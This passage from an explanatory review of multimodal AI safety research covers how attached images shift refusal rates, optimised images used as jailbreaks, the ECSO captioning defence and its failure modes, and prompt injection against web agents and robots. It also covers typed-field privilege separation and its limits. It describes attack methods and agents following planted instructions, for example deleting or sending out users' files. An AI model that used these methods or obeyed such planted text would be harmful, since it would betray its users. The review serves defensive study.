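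The two Qwen3-VL-8B models are the clearest example of a difference that text-only safety tests miss. Their refusal rates were almost identical without an image. When a blank image was included, the Instruct version refused 77.6% of the harmless requests and the Thinking version refused 27.8%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the shift was specific to the white canvas. An everyday photograph had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings. In the 17 settings they scored for image size and number, shrinking or enlarging the image or using four images changed how far the threshold moved but never reversed a clear shift. They also tried neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image. In 11 of 15 settings with a clear shift, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did or moved it the other way. In the other four, the extra length could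 explain the effect as well as the image could.

A second AI judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers it checked, and 16 of the 17 shifts held under a stricter statistical standard, so the finding that the threshold moves looks solid for these models. It is less clear how much this helps an attacker, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the other answers contained anything harmful. Some may have been vague or wrong. They also tested only open models, without the filters that a company might add to its own product.

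Chen and colleagues found no benefit from attaching a harmless image, possibly because they measured harmful answers. GPT-4o gave so few of these to bare requests (1.3%) that a small change in either direction would have been hard to detect.

Zhang and colleagues say their results refute an earlier study of ten open models, which concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text and not the image. They have shown that the image matters, but the text can still matter more. Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of harmless requests and 76.9% of harmful ones, a difference of 72 percentage points that came entirely from the text. Adding a blank image raised the first figure by 11 points and the second by 16.

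### Where the image acts inside the model

Zhang and colleagues then examined the internals of several models to find out how a blank image could change a decision about text. Their first piece of evidence came from the order of the input. In these models, the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In 19 settings the blank image came after the request, so the model's internal state while it read the request was the same with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these settings, so the image must have acted after the model had read the request and before or while it wrote the answer.

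Next, they stopped later parts of the sequence from drawing information from the image through attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a language model take in information from earlier ones. The image stayed in the input, so the sequence length did not change. With its reasoning mode off, MiMo-VL-7B-RL refused 93.9% of harmful requests with text only, 67.9% with the blank image and 96.0% with the image blocked. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 46 to 82 with the image and fell to 55 with the block. The block also removed part of the shift in both LLaVA models they tested, but its effect in a fifth model, Kimi-VL, was too uncertain to count.

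Research on text models has identified a "refusal signal", a pattern in the model's internal state at the last token of the input that distinguishes requests the model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. Zhang and colleagues measured this signal in five models before they began to respond. In three of them, the signal moved in the same direction as refusals later did. It accounted for 56% of the change in refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 81% in LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, but in MiMo-VL it predicted about twice the change that occurred. In the other two models, the signal did not change with the image, even though refusals did.

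In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues altered the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They calculated the average change that the blank image made to that state at the last token of the input, then added the change to requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100. When they subtracted the change from requests with the image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size made little difference. The image itself had raised refusals by 37, so altering this one position reproduced about half of its effect. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from one model and 100 harmless requests.

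Together these tests suggest that, in at least some models, the image affects the final decision to refuse or answer, which is a different problem from failing to recognise harm in a picture. A model could fully understand a harmful typed request and still answer it because someone had attached a harmless photograph.

Nobody has explained why the same canvas makes one model stricter and another looser. Safety training with images may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a white image made a model trained on VLGuard refuse more safe requests. A model that had seen images mostly alongside examples of refusal might well learn to associate images with refusing. One that had seen them mostly alongside ordinary questions about holiday photos and charts could learn to associate them with answering. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by training copies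 of one model on different mixtures of these examples.

### Images and sounds that a computer can optimise

Images and sound also give attackers a technical advantage, because a computer can adjust them gradually. It can make a million pixels very slightly brighter at once, but it can't move partway from one word in a model's vocabulary to another. Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, used this property to produce images and sounds that a model treats as instructions although they mean nothing to a person. Their highest attack success rates against LLaVA-1.5, an open model, were 81.3% and 86.6% on two standard sets of harmful requests. On one of those sets, typing the requests succeeded 2.7% of the time.

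The attacker needs access to the component that encodes the image or sound. Access is easy to get for a model with public weights and much harder for one that a company keeps on its own servers, unless the company built it around a public encoder. Geng and colleagues tested models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

The advantage of images over text for attackers is one of degree. Attackers have also used computers to search for strings of text that get past a model's safeguards, and Kumar and colleagues note that such strings have often worked on models other than the one they were made for. But these strings can look like gibberish, which filters have become better at catching. An optimised image can look like noise or an unremarkable pattern, so a filter built to detect harmful scenes or writing may miss it.

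### What removing images would and would not take away

A text-only version of a model would be immune to optimised images and to requests rendered as images, provided that no other component passed the images on. It would also avoid the drop in refusals caused by attaching a blank image. For a less strict model such as LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, this would raise the refusal rate for harmful requests from 29.3% back to 61.8%. Removing audio input would likewise stop attackers from benefiting from altered recordings.

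It would not stop the attacks that already work through text, and Ford and colleagues' 35% is a reminder of how many do. Someone whose image fails to arrive can type the request instead. The restriction therefore stops only the requests that succeed with an image and fail without one, and a comparison of average success rates can't reveal how many there are. It can set limits, though. If t is the success rate through text and v the success rate with images, the share of requests that the restriction stops is

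at least v − t (or zero, if that is negative)

at most v or 1 − t, whichever is smaller

Requests to Qwen VL Plus succeeded 31% of the time as text and 47% as images, so the restriction would stop between 16% and 47% of the requests in the test. For GPT-4o, the rates were 30% and 9%, so the restriction would stop at most 9% and possibly none. The exact share depends on how many requests succeeded in both forms. Ford and colleagues wrote their prompts in matched pairs, so someone with their data could find this share by counting the pairs in which only the image version worked.

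More surprisingly, some models become stricter when given an image. Gemma-3-12B refused 92.5% of harmful requests with a blank image and 76.9% without one, so removing image input would make it look less safe on a test where every request came with a picture. In practice, this would reduce security very little, because a determined attacker could always have left the picture out. It would also help people with harmless requests, because the model would refuse 4.5% of those instead of 15.6%.

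Removing image input also makes a model easier to test. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers of vision-language models repeat their safety tests with a blank image attached, using both harmful and harmless requests, because adding a picture changes how often a model refuses. A developer whose product accepts only text can rely on text-only tests.

These tests all involve users who make harmful requests themselves, rather than instructions that someone else has planted in an image. Developers can also guard against such users by checking the model's output. Azulay and colleagues found that ordinary text classifiers could flag the harmful answers their image attacks produced, even when the images had got past input checks. A text answer is the same kind of data whether the request was typed, spoken or drawn, so output checks could catch much of the misuse that comes through images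 while keeping image input available to people who need it.

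## Does converting images and sound to text make a model safer?

Converting images to text can make a model much safer if its training taught it to refuse harmful requests that are typed but not those that come with an image. The benefit shrinks or disappears when the model fails to recognise harm in its own answer, or when an attacker has disguised the request well enough to get past the model even as text. Transcribing speech should have similar effects, but nearly all the evidence concerns images.

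### Answering again without the image

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, introduced a method that later defences have built on. They named it ECSO, after the paper's title. It needs no extra training, and one vision-language model carries out all four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question with the image in view.
2. It reads its own answer and decides whether it is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer and the process stops.
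3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the image. It sees the question while writing, so that it can include the details the question depends on.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

In one example, a user uploads a picture of a gun and asks how to teach children to use "this". The model starts to explain, flags its own answer, describes the picture as a gun, and then refuses.

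Gou and colleagues based the design on how five open models answered 1,110 harmful typed questions with and without pictures. Each picture was harmless, and the question didn't depend on it. With the pictures, four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without them, nearly every answer from all five was harmless.

The models could also recognise harmful answers. When asked to classify 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe, they were right between 86.9% and 96.6% of the time. They were all less accurate when they had to judge the question and image before seeing an answer (61.3% to 90.2%). But the test was fairly easy because the safe answers came from ordinary conversations about images and the unsafe ones from harmful requests, so a model could do well just by identifying the topic.

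### How much safer ECSO made the models

The main benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, puts the harmful part of a request in the image, as a generated picture, as writing or as both. The other, VLSafe, is the set of harmful typed questions with harmless pictures. For the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Where the harmful content was | Harmful answers without ECSO | Harmful answers with ECSO |
|---|---|---|
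| Generated picture | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Writing in the image | 51.9% | 9.7% |
| Picture and writing together | 51.2% | 13.6% |
| Typed question, harmless picture | 79.5% | 8.2% |

(The paper prints much worse averages without ECSO for the two middle rows, but the figures here match its results for individual categories and the improvements it reports.) In the other four models, ECSO cut the rate of harmful answers to pictures with writing from 46.0–56.1% to 14.7–21.5%.

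These averages cover eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 categories. Gou and colleagues left out the other five, which include legal, financial and health advice, because the models did badly on them even with typed questions. For pictures with writing in those five categories, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's share of safe answers from 2.2% to 2.5%. Converting an image to text can't bring out safe behavior that the model never learned for text.

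Gou and colleagues tested whether removing the image mattered by keeping it alongside the caption in the last step. On VLSafe, the share of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. They conclude that removing the image is the key to ECSO, but on this benchmark it accounts for only about 6 of the 71 percentage points that ECSO gained. The other 65 must have come from the second attempt, the caption and the instruction to be harmless. Keeping the image reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

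### The cost in accuracy and time

ECSO had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.6% without it and 64.2% with it, and none of the five models lost more than 0.6 points. This is mainly because the models flagged at most 4.59% of their answers on any of three ordinary benchmarks, so they answered almost every question from the original image.

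These scores therefore don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if every image were converted. Qwen-VL-Chat flagged 2.88% of its MMBench answers and lost 0.6 points, which suggests that conversion lowered its accuracy on the affected questions by roughly 20 percentage points. This estimate is crude, partly because MMBench counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with the options in every order. Still, a system that converted every image could lose far more accuracy than ECSO did.

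Letting the captioner see the question helps limit the loss. In one example, a caption written with access to the question gave the positions of two elephants, which the model needed to answer, while a general caption left them out. For ShareGPT4V-7B, the model that flagged the most MMBench answers, general captions lowered the score from 66.1% to 65.8%. A system that transcribes images before any question arrives has to use general captions.

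ECSO also slows responses, since it calls the model twice for an answer that passes the self-check and four times for one that doesn't. In the tests for *VLMShield* (2026), a competing defence, ECSO added 2.52 seconds per query on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 1.83 seconds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, increases of about 31% and 47%.

### Why conversion can help, and when it might backfire

An image optimised to attack a model depends on precise pixel values. A caption of a few dozen words omits nearly all of them, so the attack works only if it also controls what the caption says.

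Conversion also puts the request into the form that the model's safety training covered. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with a neutral question and a harmful image. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% when the image contained harmful writing, but from 10% to 93% when it was a natural picture of something harmful. The study concludes that refusals depend on how much of the danger reaches the model as words, which a caption can supply. When a cartoon of a bomb replaced the word "bomb" in a request, ShareGPT4V-7B gave instructions, but it refused after its own caption had named the object.

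Some of the benefit may come just from removing the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that even a blank image makes some models, including a version of LLaVA-1.5, refuse less.

Conversion could make a model less safe if the model is more cautious with images than with text, as GPT-4o was in tests by Ford and colleagues. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as set theory problems and sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The requests succeeded 54% of the time as typed text and 34% of the time as images of the same text. An accurate transcriber would have turned the images back into typed text, which might have raised the success rate from 34% to 54%. A developer should therefore compare how a model responds to the same requests as text and as images before adding a converter.

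### When the self-check misses the harm

ECSO can fail at the self-check or at the second answer. Let h be the share of first answers that are harmful, m the share of those that the self-check misses, and r the share of second answers that are still harmful. If conversion never makes a harmless answer harmful, the share of harmful answers that reach users is

h × [m + (1 − m) × r]

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the part in brackets was about 0.10 when the harmful request was typed (8.2% divided by 79.5%) and 0.27 when it was in an image containing text (13.6% divided by 51.2%), so harmful answers got through more often when the request was in the image. If the self-check misses every harmful answer, m is 1 and ECSO has no effect, however good its captions are.

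That is close to what happened in the tests for *AVERT* (2026), a defence against instructions planted in images. With ECSO running, the planted instructions still succeeded 72.6% to 90.0% of the time, averaged over four kinds of attack. The self-check tests whether an answer is harmful, and most of the answers the attackers wanted were not harmful in that sense. For example, if a planted instruction made a shopping assistant recommend the wrong kettle, the answer would look innocent. A system that converted every image would avoid this failure, but the caption could still pass on the planted instruction.

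In their paper on decoy images, Zhang, Guan and colleagues hid harmful typed requests in programming tasks and logic problems, and attached an unrelated image so that ECSO would run. They reported that attack success rates fell by up to 73 percentage points, but largely the same team later found that most of this drop came from the test itself. ECSO's prompts repeat the user's question, and the test software had filled them with the original harmful request instead of the disguised one. In the last step, the model therefore received a plain request that it could easily refuse, whereas a real attack would supply only the disguised version.

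In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on two open models with two kinds of disguise. When ECSO's prompts contained the plain request, it cut the attack success rate by 8 to 38 points. When they contained the disguised request, the rate changed by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none of them statistically significant. Converting an image therefore doesn't help when the attack is in the typed text and the model fails to recognise it there. This doesn't overturn the results on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content was in the image and ECSO's prompts contained only what the user had typed.

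### What a caption passes on

The captioner is itself a vision model, so an attacker can target it too. Gou and colleagues tried ECSO on MiniGPT-4, an open model, with an image that other researchers had optimised to elicit hateful text. The caption was a rant against humanity, so converting the image to text had clearly not removed the attack. The model still refused in the last step, which is encouraging, but this is a single example.

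Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on GPT-4o mini in the earlier paper, using an image chosen so that its caption would tell the model to comply. With ECSO, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% with no defence. The 6% and 24% figures come from the flawed set-up, so they probably make ECSO look stronger than it is. However, many of the "successes" were only outlines of programs.

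*DefenSee* (2025), a successor to ECSO, transcribes images before the main model reasons about them. It extracts any writing and uses GPT-4o to describe the regions where the main model's attention is concentrated, as well as those it tends to neglect, in case an attacker has hidden something there. The defense therefore no longer depends on a first answer looking harmful, but an outside vision model has to process the image, and any mistakes in its descriptions are passed to the main model.

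An accurate caption can also repeat a harmful request word for word. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested how 18 models described images that contained written instructions for something harmful. GPT-5 answered directly for 97.2% of them, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4%. A simple text extractor passed on the writing 99% of the time. In a conversion pipeline, passing it on helps only if the main model or a text filter then catches the request. If the captioner refuses, the main model gets no description, even when the user is a moderator who needs to know what an image contains. Ideally, a captioner would describe the image and warn about the writing without repeating dangerous details, but the best model did this only 12.9% of the time.

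Text filters depend heavily on this conversion. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, one text-only filter blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were typed and another blocked 81, but neither blocked any when the same words were in an image. The typed part then contained only a neutral sentence pointing to the image, so the filters never received the harmful words. Accurate text extraction would supply them.

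### What a caption leaves out

Some requests are dangerous only because of what is in the picture. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, wrote 57 pairs of questions in which one word makes the difference. With a photograph of a railing at the edge of a cliff, for example, it is safe to stand behind the railing but not beyond it. Three open models had to judge both questions in a pair correctly:

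| What the model received with the question | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 43 of 57 | 39 of 57 | 28 of 57 |
| A caption | 42 of 57 | 38 of 57 | 24 of 57 |
| Neither | 23 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 10 of 57 |

The captions preserved nearly all of the benefit of the images, but the relevant details were fairly easy to put into words. A caption that mentions a railing and a cliff contains all the information the model needs, and most people would mention both.

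As a harder test, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also made 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a crack in a helmet or a detergent pod on a child's saucer. The region typically covers less than 3% of the picture, and a caption could easily leave it out. They report no caption results for these pairs, but even models that were shown the images judged only 15 to 28 of the 60 pairs correctly. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it could still answer a direct question about the hazard, such as whether a traffic light was red.

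So a model can detect a danger and fail to take it into account. In those cases, a caption that named the danger might help by putting it into words, but a caption that left it out would make a correct judgement much less likely. Researchers could test this by repeating the 60-pair test with two sets of captions, one written with knowledge of the user's question and one without.

### Transcribing speech

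A speech recogniser turns a recording into words and usually drops the tone of voice, the speaker's identity and any background sound. This could block some attacks, such as the altered recordings that Kumar and colleagues used. If a recogniser transcribed these recordings correctly, the main model would get the same words as from the unaltered speech. We can't know how much safer that would be without results for the same questions asked as typed text.

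The measured benefits of transcripts so far are for privacy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models inferred far less about speakers from transcripts than from recordings.

Transcription can fail in the same ways as captioning. An attacker can try to fool the speech recogniser, which is itself a model, and an accurate transcript of a harmful request still passes that request to the assistant. A transcript can also leave out signs of danger. If a student in the laboratory says "it's fine, carry on" while a gas alarm sounds in the background, a transcript of the words alone would make the situation seem safe. Such a transcript would also not show that a caller asking about medicine doses sounds like a young child, or that someone who says they are all right is crying.

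Recognition errors also add a risk. If a student says "fifteen millilitres" and the recogniser writes "fifty", the main model can't check the recording.

A developer could add labels to the transcript, such as "alarm sounding" or "speaker may be a child". The alarm label would restore a useful warning with little loss of privacy, but the child label would reintroduce the kind of inference about a speaker that transcription had prevented.

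A direct test would give one audio model the same harmful and harmless requests as recordings, automatic transcripts and the original typed text. Comparing recordings with transcripts would show the effect of conversion, and comparing transcripts with the typed originals would show how much of that effect came from recognition errors. The test would also need requests whose meaning depends on tone or background sound, because losing that information is the main drawback of conversion.

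### Training on images instead

The main alternative is to leave the image in place and train the model on safety examples that include images. Gou and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the MM-SafetyBench images with both pictures and writing:

| Defence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Safety training | 26.3% |
| ECSO | 13.6% |
| Safety training and ECSO | 10.8% |

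The comparison gives ECSO an advantage, because the training used only 232 of the roughly 3,000 examples in VLGuard. Training on VLGuard can be far more effective. In the experiment by Yousaf and colleagues, it stopped nearly all attacks on LLaVA-CoT, but it also made the model refuse almost every harmless request that seemed risky.

ECSO seems to cause fewer unnecessary refusals. In their paper on decoy images, Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent 100 harmless requests with an unrelated image to five commercial models. Adding ECSO changed the refusal rate by between −6 and +7 percentage points. The mistake in their attack tests doesn't affect this result, since the harmless requests had no disguise. Some models refused very often even without ECSO (79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash), but attaching the image caused those refusals. Yousaf and colleagues used different models and requests, so the size of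 ECSO's advantage is uncertain.

Training can also make a model less capable. LLaVA-1.5-7B's combined score on MME, a test of perception and reasoning about images, fell by 2.7% after training on the 232 examples, and by 5.5% after Gou and colleagues trained it with their reproduction of a fuller VLGuard recipe. When they instead trained it on answers generated with ECSO for those kinds of requests, the score did not fall, and 18.6% of its answers were harmful, a lower share than with VLGuard's own answers. Conversion can therefore supply training data for a model that later runs without conversion, which would also avoid the extra seconds per query.

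Training has a clearer advantage when the danger is only in the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks reveal the danger in the typed question, and that simple training on text examples is enough for these. On new questions that didn't reveal it, models trained on text alone did worse than models trained on both images and text. A caption could in principle supply the missing information, but only if the captioner detects the danger and mentions it.

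Developers can also add a separate filter that accepts images. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests that Zhang, Guan and colleagues put into images, and to 2% when such a filter checked the requests first. The main model still receives the full image if the filter passes it, so a blind user asking about a photograph would lose nothing unless the filter blocked it by mistake.

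## Does narrowing an agent's inputs keep out hidden instructions?

Removing one kind of input keeps out only the instructions that would have arrived through it. An agent that stops using screenshots can still follow instructions planted in the text of a page. Limiting the input to a few typed fields keeps planted instructions away from the model that takes actions, but a false value in one of those fields can still do damage.

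An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by clicking, sending email or running commands. Users in the misuse tests described earlier wanted the harmful answer, but in prompt injection the user asks for something ordinary and becomes the victim. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 test cases of this kind. In one, a user asks an agent to install some software, and the agent looks for advice on a forum, where a comment mixes genuine installation steps with harmful ones. Attackers in these tests cannot change the user's request or the model, and can write only where the site accepts text from users. But the agent has the user's access to the computer, so it can delete the user's files or send them to a stranger.

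When agents had to complete the whole task from the start, these attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

Jacob and colleagues write one step of an undefended agent as

F(p ‖ d)

where F is the model, p is the trusted prompt, d is the untrusted material, and ‖ joins the two into a single input. Developers can train a model to give priority to p. But both parts reach the model as one sequence, and nothing in that arrangement prevents it from treating a sentence in d as a command.

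### Screenshots and page text compared

An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, HTML, plain text or an accessibility tree (a structured description of the page's headings, buttons and labels). Three benchmarks tested agents with different combinations of these formats. Liao and colleagues gave seven agents either screenshots alone or screenshots with the accessibility tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports results for Gemini 2.5 Flash using the tree with and without a screenshot.

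In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a list of the page's buttons and input boxes. The test pages showed an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a session-expiry notice. Its button led to an attacker's sign-in page, a permission request or a download.

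| Model | Screenshot only | Page description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | not tested | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | not tested | 16.4% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 7.6% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% |

These attack success rates can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different attacks. No row compares a screenshot alone with a page description alone.

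Adding the tree lowered the rate for six of the seven agents that Liao and colleagues tested. They suggest that agents recognise a planted instruction more easily when they also receive it as text. Some attacks may also have failed because the agent became less competent. With the tree, the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 77.2%. But it also attempted fewer of the attacks (58.7%, down from 74.4%), so reduced competence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

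The Gemini test comes closest to measuring what happens when a developer removes images. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent received only the tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The 95% interval for the difference (with the screenshot minus without) is about −6 to +10 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show whether removing the screenshot helped. The agent also completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

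The extra list made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because it contained the buttons' labels but not the addresses they linked to. In both conditions, the pop-up's wording appeared only in the screenshot, so this test provides little evidence about instructions in page text.

Developers cannot always use accessibility trees as an agent's input. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, notes that real deployments often lack these trees, although agents in its tests generally did better with them than with screenshots.

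### What people cannot see on the page

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found more than 15,000 instructions aimed at AI systems on public web pages, about 87% of them invisible to people. Some were hidden in text the same colour as the background, others in code comments or in the headers a server sends before the page. Many came from site owners who wanted to deter or disrupt automated readers.

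A screenshot would leave out at least the 70% of hidden instructions that a browser never displays, so an agent that only looks at the page is safer from these than one that reads the page's code. But screenshots allow other attacks. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes altered pictures that make a web agent select the attacker's content instead of the best match for the user's request.

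*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also tested 13 models on 100 of the planted instructions, giving each model the page in four forms and asking for a summary. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with either HTML or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. They probably followed it most often in plain text because the conversion removes the signs that somebody had hidden the instruction, so the instruction looks like ordinary content.

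The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because these long inputs caused errors in 20.3% and 25.8% of trials. Snapshots caused errors in 3.5%, so they are a fairer comparison with plain text. A developer who flattens web pages into plain text for safety may therefore make planted instructions more effective.

### Text-only agents still follow planted text

The rates in that study are low partly because nobody had tailored the instructions to the models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions, most of them from real websites, on seven models across 1,024 tasks. In their original form, the instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each one in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, 95.0%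 against DeepSeek V3.1 and 95.4% against Kimi K2.

DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 accept only text, but that evidently did not protect them. Sonnet 5 accepts images and was much harder to attack. The models differ in many other ways, but how a developer trains a model to treat untrusted text probably matters far more here than whether the model can process images.

Training a text-only model to ignore planted instructions does not solve the problem either. Liao and colleagues tested one such model, Meta SecAlign 70B, on 50 of the most effective attacks in the benchmark. The model, which read accessibility trees, attempted the attacker's task in 52% of cases and completed it in 32%. These rates would probably be lower on a typical sample of attacks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a smaller model with the same kind of training and a separate input channel for untrusted text. That model still leaked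 a secret in 32.5% of one family of attacks.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) distinguishes between a model that resists an instruction and a system that keeps the instruction from reaching the model. A text-only agent keeps out instructions in images, but it has to rely on the model to resist those in text. An attacker may not need to know which input the agent uses, because one edit to a page can affect its screenshot, accessibility tree and HTML together, as *WAInjectBench* (2025) points out.

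One advantage of text is that some models detect planted instructions more easily in it than in screenshots. Chen and colleagues scored detectors on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on its best text format and 37.5 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped only from 83.2 to 78.7. The researchers also trained two small detectors, one for text, which scored 98.3 on HTML, and one for screenshots, which scored 93.3. A developer can therefore avoid most of the gap by training a detector specifically for screenshots.

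A model can also follow a planted instruction that it is able to detect. In 74% of the cases where one of 15 models followed a planted instruction during a task, that model had identified the instruction as an attack in a separate test.

### Robots and vehicles that read signs

A camera on a robot or vehicle creates the same problem, since anyone can put writing in front of it. *CHAI* (2025) tested misleading written signs on three systems that use vision-language models: one that chooses where a drone makes an emergency landing, one that makes driving decisions and one that tracks objects. The signs changed the systems' decisions up to 93% of the time.

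An agent may read a sign correctly but still have difficulty deciding whether the sign has any authority over it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) studies this problem by giving an agent one instruction from its user and a conflicting one on a sign in view. An accurate caption would not resolve the conflict, because it would pass the sign's words to the model that chooses the action.

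Removing the camera would keep misleading signs from reaching the model, but *CHAI* argues that it would also remove the reason for using these models. A self-driving car, for example, has to understand a road worker's handwritten warning, and its designers cannot anticipate every such message.

A typed field that lets the camera system report only "stop", "slow", "road closed" or "no sign" to the model that drives could be a compromise. A stranger's sign could then no longer introduce a new command, but a forged stop sign would still stop the car. A worker's warning that the bridge ahead has collapsed would have to be reported as "road closed", and a request to follow the white van could not be reported at all.

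### One model reads and another acts

Jacob and colleagues' type-directed privilege separation applies typed fields to agents that handle untrusted text. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to arrange a meeting with someone whose emails may contain planted instructions. Before any email arrives, the designer decides which values the model that reads the emails may pass to the model that acts, in this case a list of time slots.

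The quarantined model reads the emails and fills in the list of slots. Software forces its output into the permitted format, and the model cannot choose actions. The privileged model receives the user's request, the calendar and the list, but never the emails. It either proposes other times or books the meeting. Another model, which also cannot see the emails, writes any reply. If the calendar entry needs a description that the other person wrote, the software copies it across as a variable that the privileged model can use but cannot read.

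The method permits numbers, yes-or-no answers and menu choices like these time slots. It bars free text, which can express a command the designer never anticipated, whereas a single menu choice can only be one of the options the designer supplied. A long list of numbers could also spell out a command if each number stood for a letter, so the method keeps lists short.

Jacob and colleagues compared ordinary agents with protected ones on three tasks:

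| Task | Completed without protection | Completed with protection | Attack success without protection | Attack success with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected from the design, because the attacker's sentences never reach the model that acts. The task completion rates are more informative. The rate for scheduling did not fall, as expected, since the assistant needs little else from an email besides a list of free times.

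The shopping result is weaker evidence that fields preserve the information an agent needs. The original test environment had no product reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. Success depended on buying a product that matched the user's request, and the agent could still read the rest of the product page. Replacing the reviews with scores may have had little effect on success only because the reviews contained little the agent needed.

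About a third fewer bug fixes succeeded, even with a much more elaborate design. The quarantined model read the bug report and passed on one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of the repair's difficulty, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model that had not read the report used these to write three repair plans. A judge that had read the report then chose the best plan and returned only its number. The quarantined model's output left out the reporter's explanation of what had gone wrong, which often matters for the repair.

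### How many bits fit in a field?

A field with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, and k such fields can carry k × log₂ N. This gives

yes or no: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

a choice among eight options: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

200 free tokens from a 100,000-word vocabulary: 200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits

The last figure is an upper limit that only a random string of tokens would reach. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter. At about four letters per token, 200 tokens of ordinary English carry about 800 bits, which is still enough for a detailed set of instructions.

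A field's capacity depends on how many different values it allows, not on its type. A whole number with 1,000 digits can hold as much as those 200 tokens, since 10¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 100,000²⁰⁰. Each score in the shopping agent ranges only from 0 to 10, so it carries about 3.5 bits. Longer lists also carry more. Three whole numbers between 0 and 255 can carry 24 bits, while a hundred can carry 800, enough to spell out a message of 100 characters.

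*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system that labels each piece of an agent's data with its source and type, and ranks the types by how much information they can hold. A security rule could then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an important action, because the answer carries at most one bit, but block a free-text answer from the same email. This limit applies to each answer separately, so an agent that asks 50 yes-or-no questions about untrusted material can receive up to 50 bits.

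### A false value in a valid field

Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if it decides something important. Suppose a payment agent uses its quarantined model to check whether a supplier has confirmed a change of bank account. A forged email can make the model return "yes", which is a valid value for the field and contains no instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

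A designer can limit the damage from false values by choosing how the agent combines them. If a shopping agent uses the median review score, for example, one dishonest review among many has little effect. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still set the median.

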